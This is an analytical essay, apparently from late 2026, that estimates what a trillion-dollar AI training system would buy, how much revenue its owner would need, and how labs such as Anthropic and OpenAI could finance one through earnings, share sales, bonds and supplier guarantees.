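A trillion dollars of rental contracts could in principle pay for a trillion-dollar system. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts the yearly cost of one gigawatt at $9–11 billion, including electricity and buildings, and notes that the buyer of the chips needs about five years of payments to recover the cost. A five-year contract for one gigawatt therefore totals $45–55 billion, close to what the gigawatt costs to build. A company that signed a trillion dollars of such contracts would get about 20 GW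 if they were all for one site and started on the same day.

Anthropic's payments are spread much more thinly. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030. Its payments over those four and a quarter years average a little more than $100 billion a year, enough to rent about 10 GW at the usual price. Building 10 GW costs about $400 billion, so contracts nominally worth a trillion dollars give Anthropic the use of perhaps $400 billion worth of data centers at a time.

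Anthropic may get less capacity, because some of its compute is expensive. SpaceXAI charges it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. The two Colossus sites will have roughly 1.8 GW of equipment when Colossus 2 is complete in 2027. Even if Anthropic had both sites to itself, it would be paying $20 billion a year per gigawatt, about twice the usual price, unless SpaceXAI also supplies capacity from elsewhere. Epoch AI suspected a large premium in the first version of this deal, which was worth up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic may be paying partly for the right to leave at 90 days' notice.

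The capacity is also divided among TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia and AMD chips, which need different software and connect in different ways, so a developer would have trouble using them all for one training run. TPUs are the largest group in Anthropic's list, with about half of the money if the estimated later deliveries are included. The computing power from each gigawatt also varies by chip. Epoch AI credits Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, where Anthropic uses Trainium chips, with 818,000 H100-equivalents from 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Nvidia chips at Abilene provide 1,019,000 from 824 megawatts, over 50% more per watt.

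OpenAI relies mostly on one chipmaker, but its capacity is scattered too. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed it as a user of twelve sites, several of them shared with Microsoft and many still without working chips.

### Training, experiments and customers

Labs also have to divide their compute between final training runs, experiments and customers, and Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence so far of how they do it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to serving free users, which leaves at least 66%, or $5.9 billion, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, at most 44% went to serving paying customers.

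The small share for customers partly reflects a shortage of compute. Anthropic told investors that demand consistently exceeded its compute, so with more chips it would probably have served more customers. The company treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool.

It also does not separate final training runs from experiments, but the final runs were probably a small part of the $5.9 billion. Bengio and colleagues gave a figure of $500 million for the most advanced models of early 2026, and one run at that cost would be about 8% of the total. Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024, when about $5 billion of an estimated $7 billion in compute spending went to research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other research.

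A training system can be large even if it uses a small share of a lab's compute over the year. For example, a run that takes half of the fleet for two months uses only a twelfth of the year's compute. The system can only be as large as the part of the fleet that the lab can take away from customers and researchers at once. If Anthropic gave pretraining the quarter to a third of its compute that Nesov assumes, $400 billion worth of data centers would contain a training system worth about $100–130 billion.

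### The largest sites compared with 20–24 GW

The largest site changes often. New Carlisle was still ahead of Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026, when Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, but Colossus 2 was first by the end of the month. The table compares Colossus 2 with the largest planned sites and with the 20–24 GW that a trillion dollars buys at 2026 prices.

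| Site | Computing equipment | Approximate cost | Share of 20–24 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, in use in November 2026 | 1.25 GW | $47 billion | 5–6% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, under construction for 2028 | 2.26 GW | $86 billion | 9–11% |
| Piketon, first phase, planned for 2028 | 0.8 GW | $30–40 billion | 3–4% |
| Piketon, complete, planned for 2032 | 8 GW | $500 billion | 33–40% |

Epoch AI's ranking by planned size leaves out Piketon. The ranking includes a planned site only when construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. Fairwater is followed by New Carlisle (1.9 GW), OpenAI's site in New Mexico (1.75 GW), Meta's Hyperion (1.6 GW) and the finished Colossus 2 (1.5 GW). Together the five would have 9.1 GW, less than half the capacity of a trillion-dollar system. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have only 15.7 GW of computing equipment between them,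 which would cost about $600 billion at Epoch AI's standard price.

If Piketon is the world's largest site when it is finished in 2032, the largest site's capacity will have grown only about 1.4× a year from Colossus 2's present level, compared with 2.3× a year since mid-2024. Someone may still announce a larger site. According to Epoch AI, the biggest sites of recent years went from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a system for 2030 does not have to be under construction yet. But those sites had about a gigawatt each, and SB Energy expects to need six years to build eight gigawatts.

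## How much would such a system have to earn?

The owner of a trillion-dollar training system would need revenue of roughly $370–670 billion a year to pay for it. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year and OpenAI at about $50 billion. Whether it is reasonable to bet on closing that gap depends on how big the market for AI is and how much a better model adds to sales.

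### Repaying a trillion dollars

Suppose a company borrows the whole trillion dollars at 8% interest and repays it in equal yearly installments. For a loan P at interest rate r over n years, each installment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Over five years, that comes to $250 billion a year. The 8% rate is realistic, since lenders charge 5.75–8.5% on most of the debt behind Anthropic's leased chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

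Five years is a suitable repayment period for chips, but buildings and power equipment last much longer. If they make up a third of the cost and the company repays that third over 15 years, it pays $39 billion a year for them and $167 billion a year for the computing equipment. The annual total falls to $206 billion.

A system drawing 24 GW around the clock uses about 210 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $17 billion at 8 cents each. Staff, maintenance, insurance and property taxes might add 2% of the purchase price, or $20 billion, each year. These running costs bring the total to about $243 billion a year, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That is at the low end of the $10–15 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

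AI companies earn back the cost of training by selling access to the finished models, and serving customers takes additional chips and electricity. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served customers. After also paying for marketing and the fees of the cloud companies that resell its models, it kept 66 cents. The table shows how much revenue would cover the cost of the training system at that margin and at two lower ones.

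| Life of the chips | Yearly cost of the system | Revenue needed at a 66% margin | At 50% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $335 billion | $510 billion | $670 billion | $1,120 billion |
| 5 years | $243 billion | $370 billion | $490 billion | $810 billion |
| 7 years | $204 billion | $310 billion | $410 billion | $680 billion |

The amount the system would have to earn depends more on the life of the chips than on the interest rate. Raising the rate from 8% to 12% adds $28 billion a year, while cutting the life from five years to three adds $92 billion. Most chips would still work after three years, but they would have to compete with better ones. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, a rival would get 2.7 times as much compute per dollar after three years and 5.4 times as much after five.

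The $370 billion figure is a minimum because it leaves nothing for salaries, research on other machines or shareholders. Anthropic spent at least 36% of its first-half revenue on compute for training, research and internal use, and made a small operating loss. If a trillion-dollar system costing $243 billion a year took the same share of revenue, its owner would need to earn about $670 billion a year. Amodei's illustrative numbers in the interview give a similar result. He imagined a company that earns $150 billion from customers, spends $50 billion on serving them and $50 billion on training, and keeps $50 billion as profit. Training takes a third of revenue in that example, and at that share the owner would need about $730 billion a year.

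A company that also served customers from the same system could manage with less revenue. Anthropic's entire compute bill was 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). At that ratio, a $243 billion compute bill would correspond to $440 billion of revenue.

### AI revenue in 2026

AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). It passed $47 billion by May and was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Anthropic's November filing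 gives $81 billion for 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Growth therefore slowed from about 33% a month before August to 8% a month afterwards, which is still 2.4× a year. Anthropic's booked revenue shows the same slowdown. Based on Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), it was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. It then rose to about $17 billion in the third.

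OpenAI started the year ahead, with annualized revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion two months later, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026). That figure was above $40 billion by August and close to $50 billion by the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

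The two companies calculate these figures differently, and the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. Investors had believed that OpenAI's September figure was about $70 billion. One explanation, from an unnamed source in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), is that the $70 billion figure included all the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's.

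Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 1.5× a year for four years to reach $370 billion a year by October 2030, or 1.7× a year to reach $670 billion. Both rates are well below its recent pace, and forecasts have so far been much too low. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that Anthropic hoped for as much as $15.2 billion in 2026, but it booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months, Mint reports. Some investors are already counting on revenue of the necessary size. The data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030.

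That revenue is not secure, though. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth could decline, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

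The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI* gives a much larger revenue target, attributing to Amodei the view that Anthropic must reach $1 trillion a year within a few years to stay ahead of its own spending. In the interview with Patel, he was describing the danger of ordering too much compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore favored commitments that hundreds of billions in revenue could support.

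The first year of his hypothetical has nearly come true. If Anthropic's annualized revenue keeps growing at its August-to-October pace, it will be about $94 billion at the end of December. Reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027 would take more than tenfold growth that year, over four times the recent yearly rate.

### How large the market could be

In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov wrote that if AI does not get much better, the leading companies might earn about as much as today's technology giants do from products that are mildly useful to everyone, or around $100 billion a year. That would be enough for one company to build a $200 billion, 5 GW system every two years. If AI does get much better, he compared the possible market to some portion of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

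A trillion-dollar system needs a market between these two. Anthropic alone is already close to the lower one. For the upper one, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year. The required $370–670 billion is around 1% of that. But customers won't pay an AI company the full value of the work its models do. If the company collects a fifth of that value, its models have to do work worth $1.9–3.4 trillion a year, or 4–7% of the world's pay. That is far more work than a mildly useful product could do, but far less than full automation.

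### How much training is profitable?

Even in a large market, a company should spend more on training only if the better model brings in more than it costs. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, turn this into a model of a single company with no competitors. The company chooses the number of parameters n, the amount of training data d and the amount of output t that it sells. The model's quality is

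q = min(a·n^α, b·d^β)

so parameters and data have to grow together. The constants a and b rise as methods improve, and α and β are both about 0.3. Each customer buys only if quality is above some personal threshold, so a better model attracts more customers and fetches a higher price. The price is ω·f(q) − δt, where ω and δ are constants and f describes how demand responds to quality. Training takes 6nd FLOP and serving takes 2nt, and one dollar buys E FLOP. Profit is therefore

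ω·t·f(q) − δt² − (6nd + 2nt)/E

The answer depends mainly on a number γ, which sets how quickly demand tails off as quality rises. At γ = −1 demand is proportional to quality. At γ = 0 it follows the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. Hao and Merrill prove that, except at γ = 0, the most profitable training budget grows no faster than

a^(−2γ/(1+αγ)) × (E/ρ)^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ))

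where ρ is the amount of data needed per parameter. At γ = 0 the limit is a²E/ρ. Better hardware and better methods raise the budget because they make each improvement in quality cheaper.

They then use Epoch AI's estimates that price-performance improves 1.37× a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. This gives a limit of 4.11× a year for logarithmic demand and 7.59× for proportional demand. Training compute grows about 5× a year, so they conclude that this is too fast to be profitable unless demand is close to proportional, with γ at about −0.77 or below.

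This comparison contains two mistakes, which bias it in opposite directions. The first is that the 5× is growth in FLOP, but the limits are in dollars. Since a dollar buys 1.37× as many FLOP each year, spending grows only about 3.6× a year, which is below even the 4.11× limit. The second is in how Hao and Merrill treat methods. They assume that a and b each rise by a factor of √3 a year, which in their own quality formula would cut the compute needed 39-fold a year. For a threefold cut, each would have to rise by a factor of only 1.18.

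After both corrections, spending can grow profitably at up to about 1.9× a year with logarithmic demand and 2.9× with proportional demand. Spending on training runs is growing at 3.6× a year, which is too fast under either assumption. Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest training systems has grown more slowly, at 2.35× a year, which would be profitable only if demand is close to proportional.

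The case for such a system is even weaker in the model if training data runs out. The company then has no reason to train a larger AI model, so the most profitable budget falls as better hardware makes the same training run cheaper.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the amount customers will pay for a given level of quality stays fixed. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, partly because businesses were still learning what to use AI for, and a market growing for that reason can support faster spending. Hao and Merrill also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. They acknowledge that demand might rise more than proportionally with quality if better AI is exceptionally transformative. Sam Altman has similarly argued that the economic value of AI rises much faster than its intelligence.

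### The case for spending $25 trillion

A model of the whole economy gives a very different answer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how much a society should invest in AI to maximize the lifetime well-being of a typical household. In the model, investment buys compute, and training on more compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. The remaining compute runs digital workers, who add to output, and society reinvests part of that output in more compute. With the default settings, the best investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, according to Potlogea and Ho. That is roughly a quarter of world output, enough to buy 25 systems in one year at a trillion dollars each.

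The world pays $50 trillion a year for labor. If AI can eventually do all of that work, then, very crudely, a $25 trillion investment would pay for itself by bringing full automation forward by six months.

Potlogea and Ho tested how much the result depends on investors' confidence. They assumed that developers would capture only part of the value of their research, and that there was an even chance AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. The best initial investment fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far more than anyone was spending. They could not fully explain the gap between the model's result and actual investment, but took it as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

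GATE's assumptions and growth forecast are better reasons to distrust its $25 trillion result. The model assumes that AI can replace workers in any task without robots or other equipment, and that enough compute and research will eventually automate everything. It largely leaves out the years companies need to adopt a new technology and to build power plants and chip factories. With its default settings, it predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI has since called the $25 trillion result dubious.

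Other critics think GATE is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, objected that it effectively ignores AI that is faster or more capable than people and does not clearly account for AI's contribution to AI research. Fixing these problems could make the best investment even larger.

The GATE model counts benefits to everyone, including customers who get cheap labor and competitors who copy the methods, but a company and its lenders can count only what customers pay the company. Even a perfect version of GATE would therefore not show that a trillion-dollar system is a good investment for the company that builds it. GATE does show that a trillion dollars is small compared with the value of widespread automation, so the main doubt is whether and when automation will come.

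### Building in steps

That doubt is a reason to build gradually, as Epoch AI expects investors to do, with each step increasing compute about tenfold.

An invented example shows why building a smaller system first pays. Suppose a trillion-dollar system has a 20% chance of earning $3 trillion over its life and otherwise earns $300 billion. Building it immediately loses $160 billion on average. Suppose investors can find out which case is true by first building a $100 billion system that earns back only half its cost. They lose $50 billion on the test, but they build the big system only if it will earn $3 trillion, for a profit of $2 trillion. On average they come out $350 billion ahead, or about $290 billion if the result takes two years and they discount the later profit at 8% a year.

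In practice the test is less informative. A $100 billion system cannot fully show what one ten times larger would do, because some abilities appear abruptly. The results also come late. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which is the kind of evidence investors want. But Anthropic buys its capacity 12–18 months ahead, so it has to place the next orders before it knows what the last ones will earn. Its commitments for the next few years already average more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present revenue.

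Competition makes waiting even harder. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute was much better than $300 billion, Patel replied that it was if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amodei's finance chief, Krishna Rao, considers falling behind the frontier by buying too little compute just as bad as going out of business by buying too much.

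Revenue in 2026 suggests that AI companies earn less when their models fall behind. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2 had a weaker reception. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter after its models had lost ground to competitors.

If customers switch this easily, labs may spend more than is good for them as a group. Suppose two labs share $800 billion a year, after the cost of serving customers, and a lab that outspends the other by $150 billion a year gets 70% of the money. Outspending raises a lab's income from $400 billion to $560 billion, a gain of $160 billion for $150 billion of spending. The other lab is left with $240 billion, but would have $250 billion after matching the spending. Both therefore spend the extra money, and each ends up $150 billion a year worse off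 than if neither had.

Competition can also reduce the money available to repay the investment. OpenAI has cut prices on some models to compete with cheaper alternatives, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Amodei expects the leading labs to keep their margins because there are few of them and their models differ. If he is wrong and margins fall from 66% to 30%, a trillion-dollar system with chips that last five years would need $810 billion a year in revenue instead of $370 billion.

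## Who could pay for it, and what would make them stop?

The money for a trillion-dollar system would probably come from a hyperscaler's earnings, new shares and several hundred billion dollars of debt. A lab could not borrow that much on its own credit, so a chipmaker or cloud company would have to provide a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the lab stopped paying. Investors have already lent tens of billions of dollars on such terms. The backstops may run out before the lenders' money does, because only a handful of companies are financially strong enough to provide them.

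### Earnings and new shares

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh found that the five largest had combined capex of about $97 billion in 2020. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed their combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before investment).

Amazon's capital spending far exceeds its operating cash. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, reports that the company took in $42.4 billion of operating cash in the quarter to September and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet's operating cash fell $9.1 billion short of its capital spending. Amazon would spend a trillion dollars in a little over three years at its current pace, though this includes warehouses and all its data centers. Its operating cash would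 take six years to reach that sum.

Analysts expect capex to grow more slowly from here. Swedroe's *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand* cites a projection by the rating agency Moody's that the hyperscalers' combined capex will be $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, they would spend about $2 trillion in 2030, and a trillion-dollar system would cost half of that year's total. In Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*, a Wells Fargo analyst says most investors expect a meaningful slowdown in 2028.

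A lab can also sell shares, which suit a risky project because they carry no fixed repayments. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, but raising a trillion dollars would take about twelve offerings of that size. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. To raise a trillion at that price, it would have to give new shareholders 44% of the company, and it already had to cut both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought.

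Shareholders borrow some of the money they invest in labs. SoftBank completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI on 1 October. A few days earlier it had borrowed a record $11 billion at nearly 10%, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. SoftBank, not OpenAI, has to repay that loan, so SoftBank is less able to help if OpenAI needs more money.

### Bonds and private credit

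Debt now fills most of the gap. By early December, AI-related borrowers had issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, according to Reuters' *Analysis:AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The hyperscalers accounted for $279 billion, more than 2.5 times their bond sales in all of 2025.

They also borrow in less visible ways. Meta's Hyperion data center, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes, costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion to Blue Owl, a private credit firm (it lends investors' money outside the banking system). Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, or 90% of the cost. Meta will rent the site under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and may leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the venture sells the site, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price.

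Meta is certain to pay either the later rents or, if it leaves, whatever the guarantee requires. Accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet because neither payment is certain on its own. In return, Meta bears a higher interest rate, since the venture borrowed at 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Moody's counts $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, with $660 billion of that off their balance sheets.

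Hyperion's $30 billion comes to about $15 billion per gigawatt, so it can cover few if any chips. This is typical of outside lenders, who have mostly paid for buildings and power while the hyperscalers have bought the chips themselves. But chips and other computing equipment make up two-thirds of the cost of a training system, and they lose value much faster than buildings. A lab without a hyperscaler's cash needs lenders who will accept chips as security.

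### The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic found such lenders in 2026. According to Epoch AI, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic.

A company separate from Anthropic, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the equipment that secures it. They are due to release around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Keeping the debt, racks and lease in one company also lets each party see exactly which payments and machines it has a claim on.

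The debt has three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors. If that doesn't fully repay them, Broadcom pays the rest, up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors get only what remains after the A1 and A2 investors are repaid.

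The difference between A2's 5.75% rate and B's 8.5% roughly indicates what Broadcom's promise is worth. On A2's $24 billion, that 2.75-point difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit, because A2 would be safer than B even without the promise. If Anthropic defaulted while owing the full amount and the racks sold for $32 billion, A1 and A2 would get all $30 billion back without Broadcom's help, while B would recover only $2 billion of its $4.5 billion. Part of the 2.75 points therefore compensates B's investors for being repaid last. Nobody can tell how much, because the deal has no layer that ranks equally with A2 but lacks Broadcom's backstop.

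The gap also hints at how risky lenders consider Anthropic. Suppose that B's investors would lose everything in a default, A2's would lose nothing, and neither group wants extra return for uncertainty. The two rates are then equally attractive if Anthropic has a 2.5% chance of defaulting each year, or about 12% over the five-year lease. The true figure could be lower, because investors do want extra return for uncertainty, or higher, because B's investors would probably recover something.

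Epoch AI considers the B layer important because it shows that some investors will take Anthropic's risk directly. But they did so for only 13% of the money.

### Google's and Nvidia's guarantees

Five project companies have borrowed a total of $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data center capacity for Anthropic. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and pass the capacity on to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

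Lake Mariner's lenders still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 investors in the chip deal. Epoch AI suggests that the lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's support. A building under construction earns no rent, and Google's backstop for the lease starts only when the lease does.

In August 2026, Nvidia signed a much larger guarantee, which sets a minimum value for the first 4.25 GW of OpenAI's campus in Ohio. If OpenAI defaults, the owner, SB Energy, first looks for another tenant at the same rent, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. If it cannot find one, it tries to sell the site, and Nvidia pays any shortfall between the sale price and the guaranteed minimum, up to $105 billion in total. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, adds that Nvidia may take over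 the lease instead, and that OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. Nvidia would recover little of that money if OpenAI were insolvent.

This guarantee also covers only finished buildings, so SB Energy still has to find lenders who will bear the construction risk. In August it had not settled the split between equity and debt, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). The chips will need separate financing, which Nvidia has discussed providing.

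Nvidia has a strong reason to help, because it expects as much as $200 billion of revenue from the first 4.25 GW. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier is supporting its own customer. Jensen Huang denies this and says Nvidia is securing sites that can take several generations of its chips. Either way, if OpenAI fails, Nvidia loses a large customer just as it has to pay out on the guarantee.

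### Governments

The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could buy a trillion-dollar system over five years with about 3% of its budget, but it has shown no sign of wanting to. President Trump announced OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan from the White House in January 2025. However, Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) points out that the government was neither the plan's guarantor nor its customer, roles it had filled for the Apollo program. In Ohio the commerce and energy secretaries have been closely involved, and part of the campus lies on federal land, but the financing described so far is private.

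Guaranteeing the loans would cost a government much less up front than buying the system. It would also provide a guarantor that can absorb a loss of several hundred billion dollars, which is what the private market lacks most. But taxpayers would bear the risk that AI revenue falls short, which may be hard to defend while many communities oppose the data centers.

### Are lenders reaching their limit?

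In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its main evidence was that lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and buildings, under a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI argued that lenders who were willing to provide this much when Anthropic was small should provide much more once it had grown.

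Two months later, Hoffman's *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026) described growing "fear and exasperation" among the lenders. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, more than 30 bankers, investors and others involved in data center deals all said that raising money had become significantly harder than a few months before. A large European bank was close to the most it could lend to the sector, and selling old loans to make room for new ones can take five months. Some insurers had reached their limits. The yield on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%.

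Lenders are also reading the contracts more closely. Some tenants can leave if a data center is three or six months late, and the lender would then have an unfinished building and no rent. Investors became more worried after Oracle sent a notice seeking to defer payments if a large data center in New Mexico were delayed. Some of the $18 billion of debt for an Oracle project in New Mexico has since sold for about 80 cents on the dollar, The Business Times reports. A trillion-dollar system would be especially exposed to this problem because it would need new power plants and take years to build.

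The worst damage has been at companies that rent out AI chips and have little other income. CoreWeave, the best known of them, had $72 billion of liabilities in October, when trading in its debt implied a chance of more than 60% that it would default. By December its ordinary bonds were yielding about 17.5%. Reuters also measured how much the extra interest over safe bonds had risen in three months:

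| Borrower | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |

The selloff has hardly affected the four strongest companies. Even CoreWeave can still borrow if a contract with a strong customer backs the loan. In early December it raised $4.35 billion against AI chips that it uses to serve Meta, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders and accepted a rate 3 percentage points above the benchmark, relying much more on Meta's contract than on CoreWeave's own credit.

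Total lending has swung widely. A chart in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows AI debt issuance falling from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Between 29 October and 5 November, four companies alone raised $50 billion and €15 billion, Moltzen reports. One bad month is therefore weak evidence that lenders have run out of money, though the higher rates and tougher terms have lasted longer than the drop in lending.

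In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that by November the Bank was warning that the financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank put the hyperscalers' financial exposure at more than $4 trillion and saw some private credit funds becoming more selective. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because a financial system can keep lending to AI companies while it becomes more fragile.

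Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for the hyperscalers and the projects they back. It looks too optimistic for everyone else, because its evidence comes from deals that investors made before the autumn.

### From $35 billion to a trillion

The computing equipment in a trillion-dollar system would cost about $680 billion, as much as twenty deals like Anthropic's. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, the companies behind that deal, call it the first transaction of a platform they expect to support more than 20 GW for several labs through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 GW of chips would cost nearly $700 billion.

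Lenders might well accept a trillion dollars of debt if revenue kept pace. They lent more than five dollars for Anthropic's chips and buildings per dollar of the company's annualized revenue. At that ratio, a company with $180 billion of revenue could borrow a trillion. A lab earning the $370 billion a year needed to pay for the system would borrow less than three times its revenue. But the lab would have to order the system years before earning that revenue.

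Finding a guarantor would be harder. Broadcom's maximum exposure in the first deal is 84% of the debt. The same share of $680 billion of equipment would be about $570 billion. Nvidia originally planned to guarantee all of OpenAI's Ohio campus, which could have exposed it to about $250 billion. Its shares fell 5% in late July after news of the talks, and the companies then cut the guarantee to $105 billion to address investors' concerns. If $250 billion was too much for Nvidia's shareholders, no single company could guarantee $570 billion for now. Several companies could share the guarantee, but there are few candidates, and the existing deals already rely on them. A Citadel Securities analyst quoted by Bloomberg expects trouble finding buyers for so much debt that depends on the same few guarantors.

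If lenders provided 70% of a trillion dollars over three years, they would have to supply $233 billion a year for one project, nearly half of all the AI debt that Reuters counted in 2026. Large investors limit how much they lend to any one borrower, and splitting the loan among twenty legal entities would not help much if one lab had to make all the payments.

A hyperscaler could fund the system more easily, because it needs no guarantor and can spread the cost over several years of earnings. If it borrowed half of the trillion over four years, it would need $125 billion a year from lenders, less than half of what all the hyperscalers together raised in 2026. It would have to fund the other $125 billion a year from its own cash while keeping up the rest of its business. The largest hyperscalers could do that, but their shareholders would have to accept several years with little or no free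 cash. A hyperscaler that trained its own models, such as Google, might take that risk. Otherwise it would want a long contract from a lab, and the financing would again depend on the lab's revenue.

### Canals, railroads and telecoms

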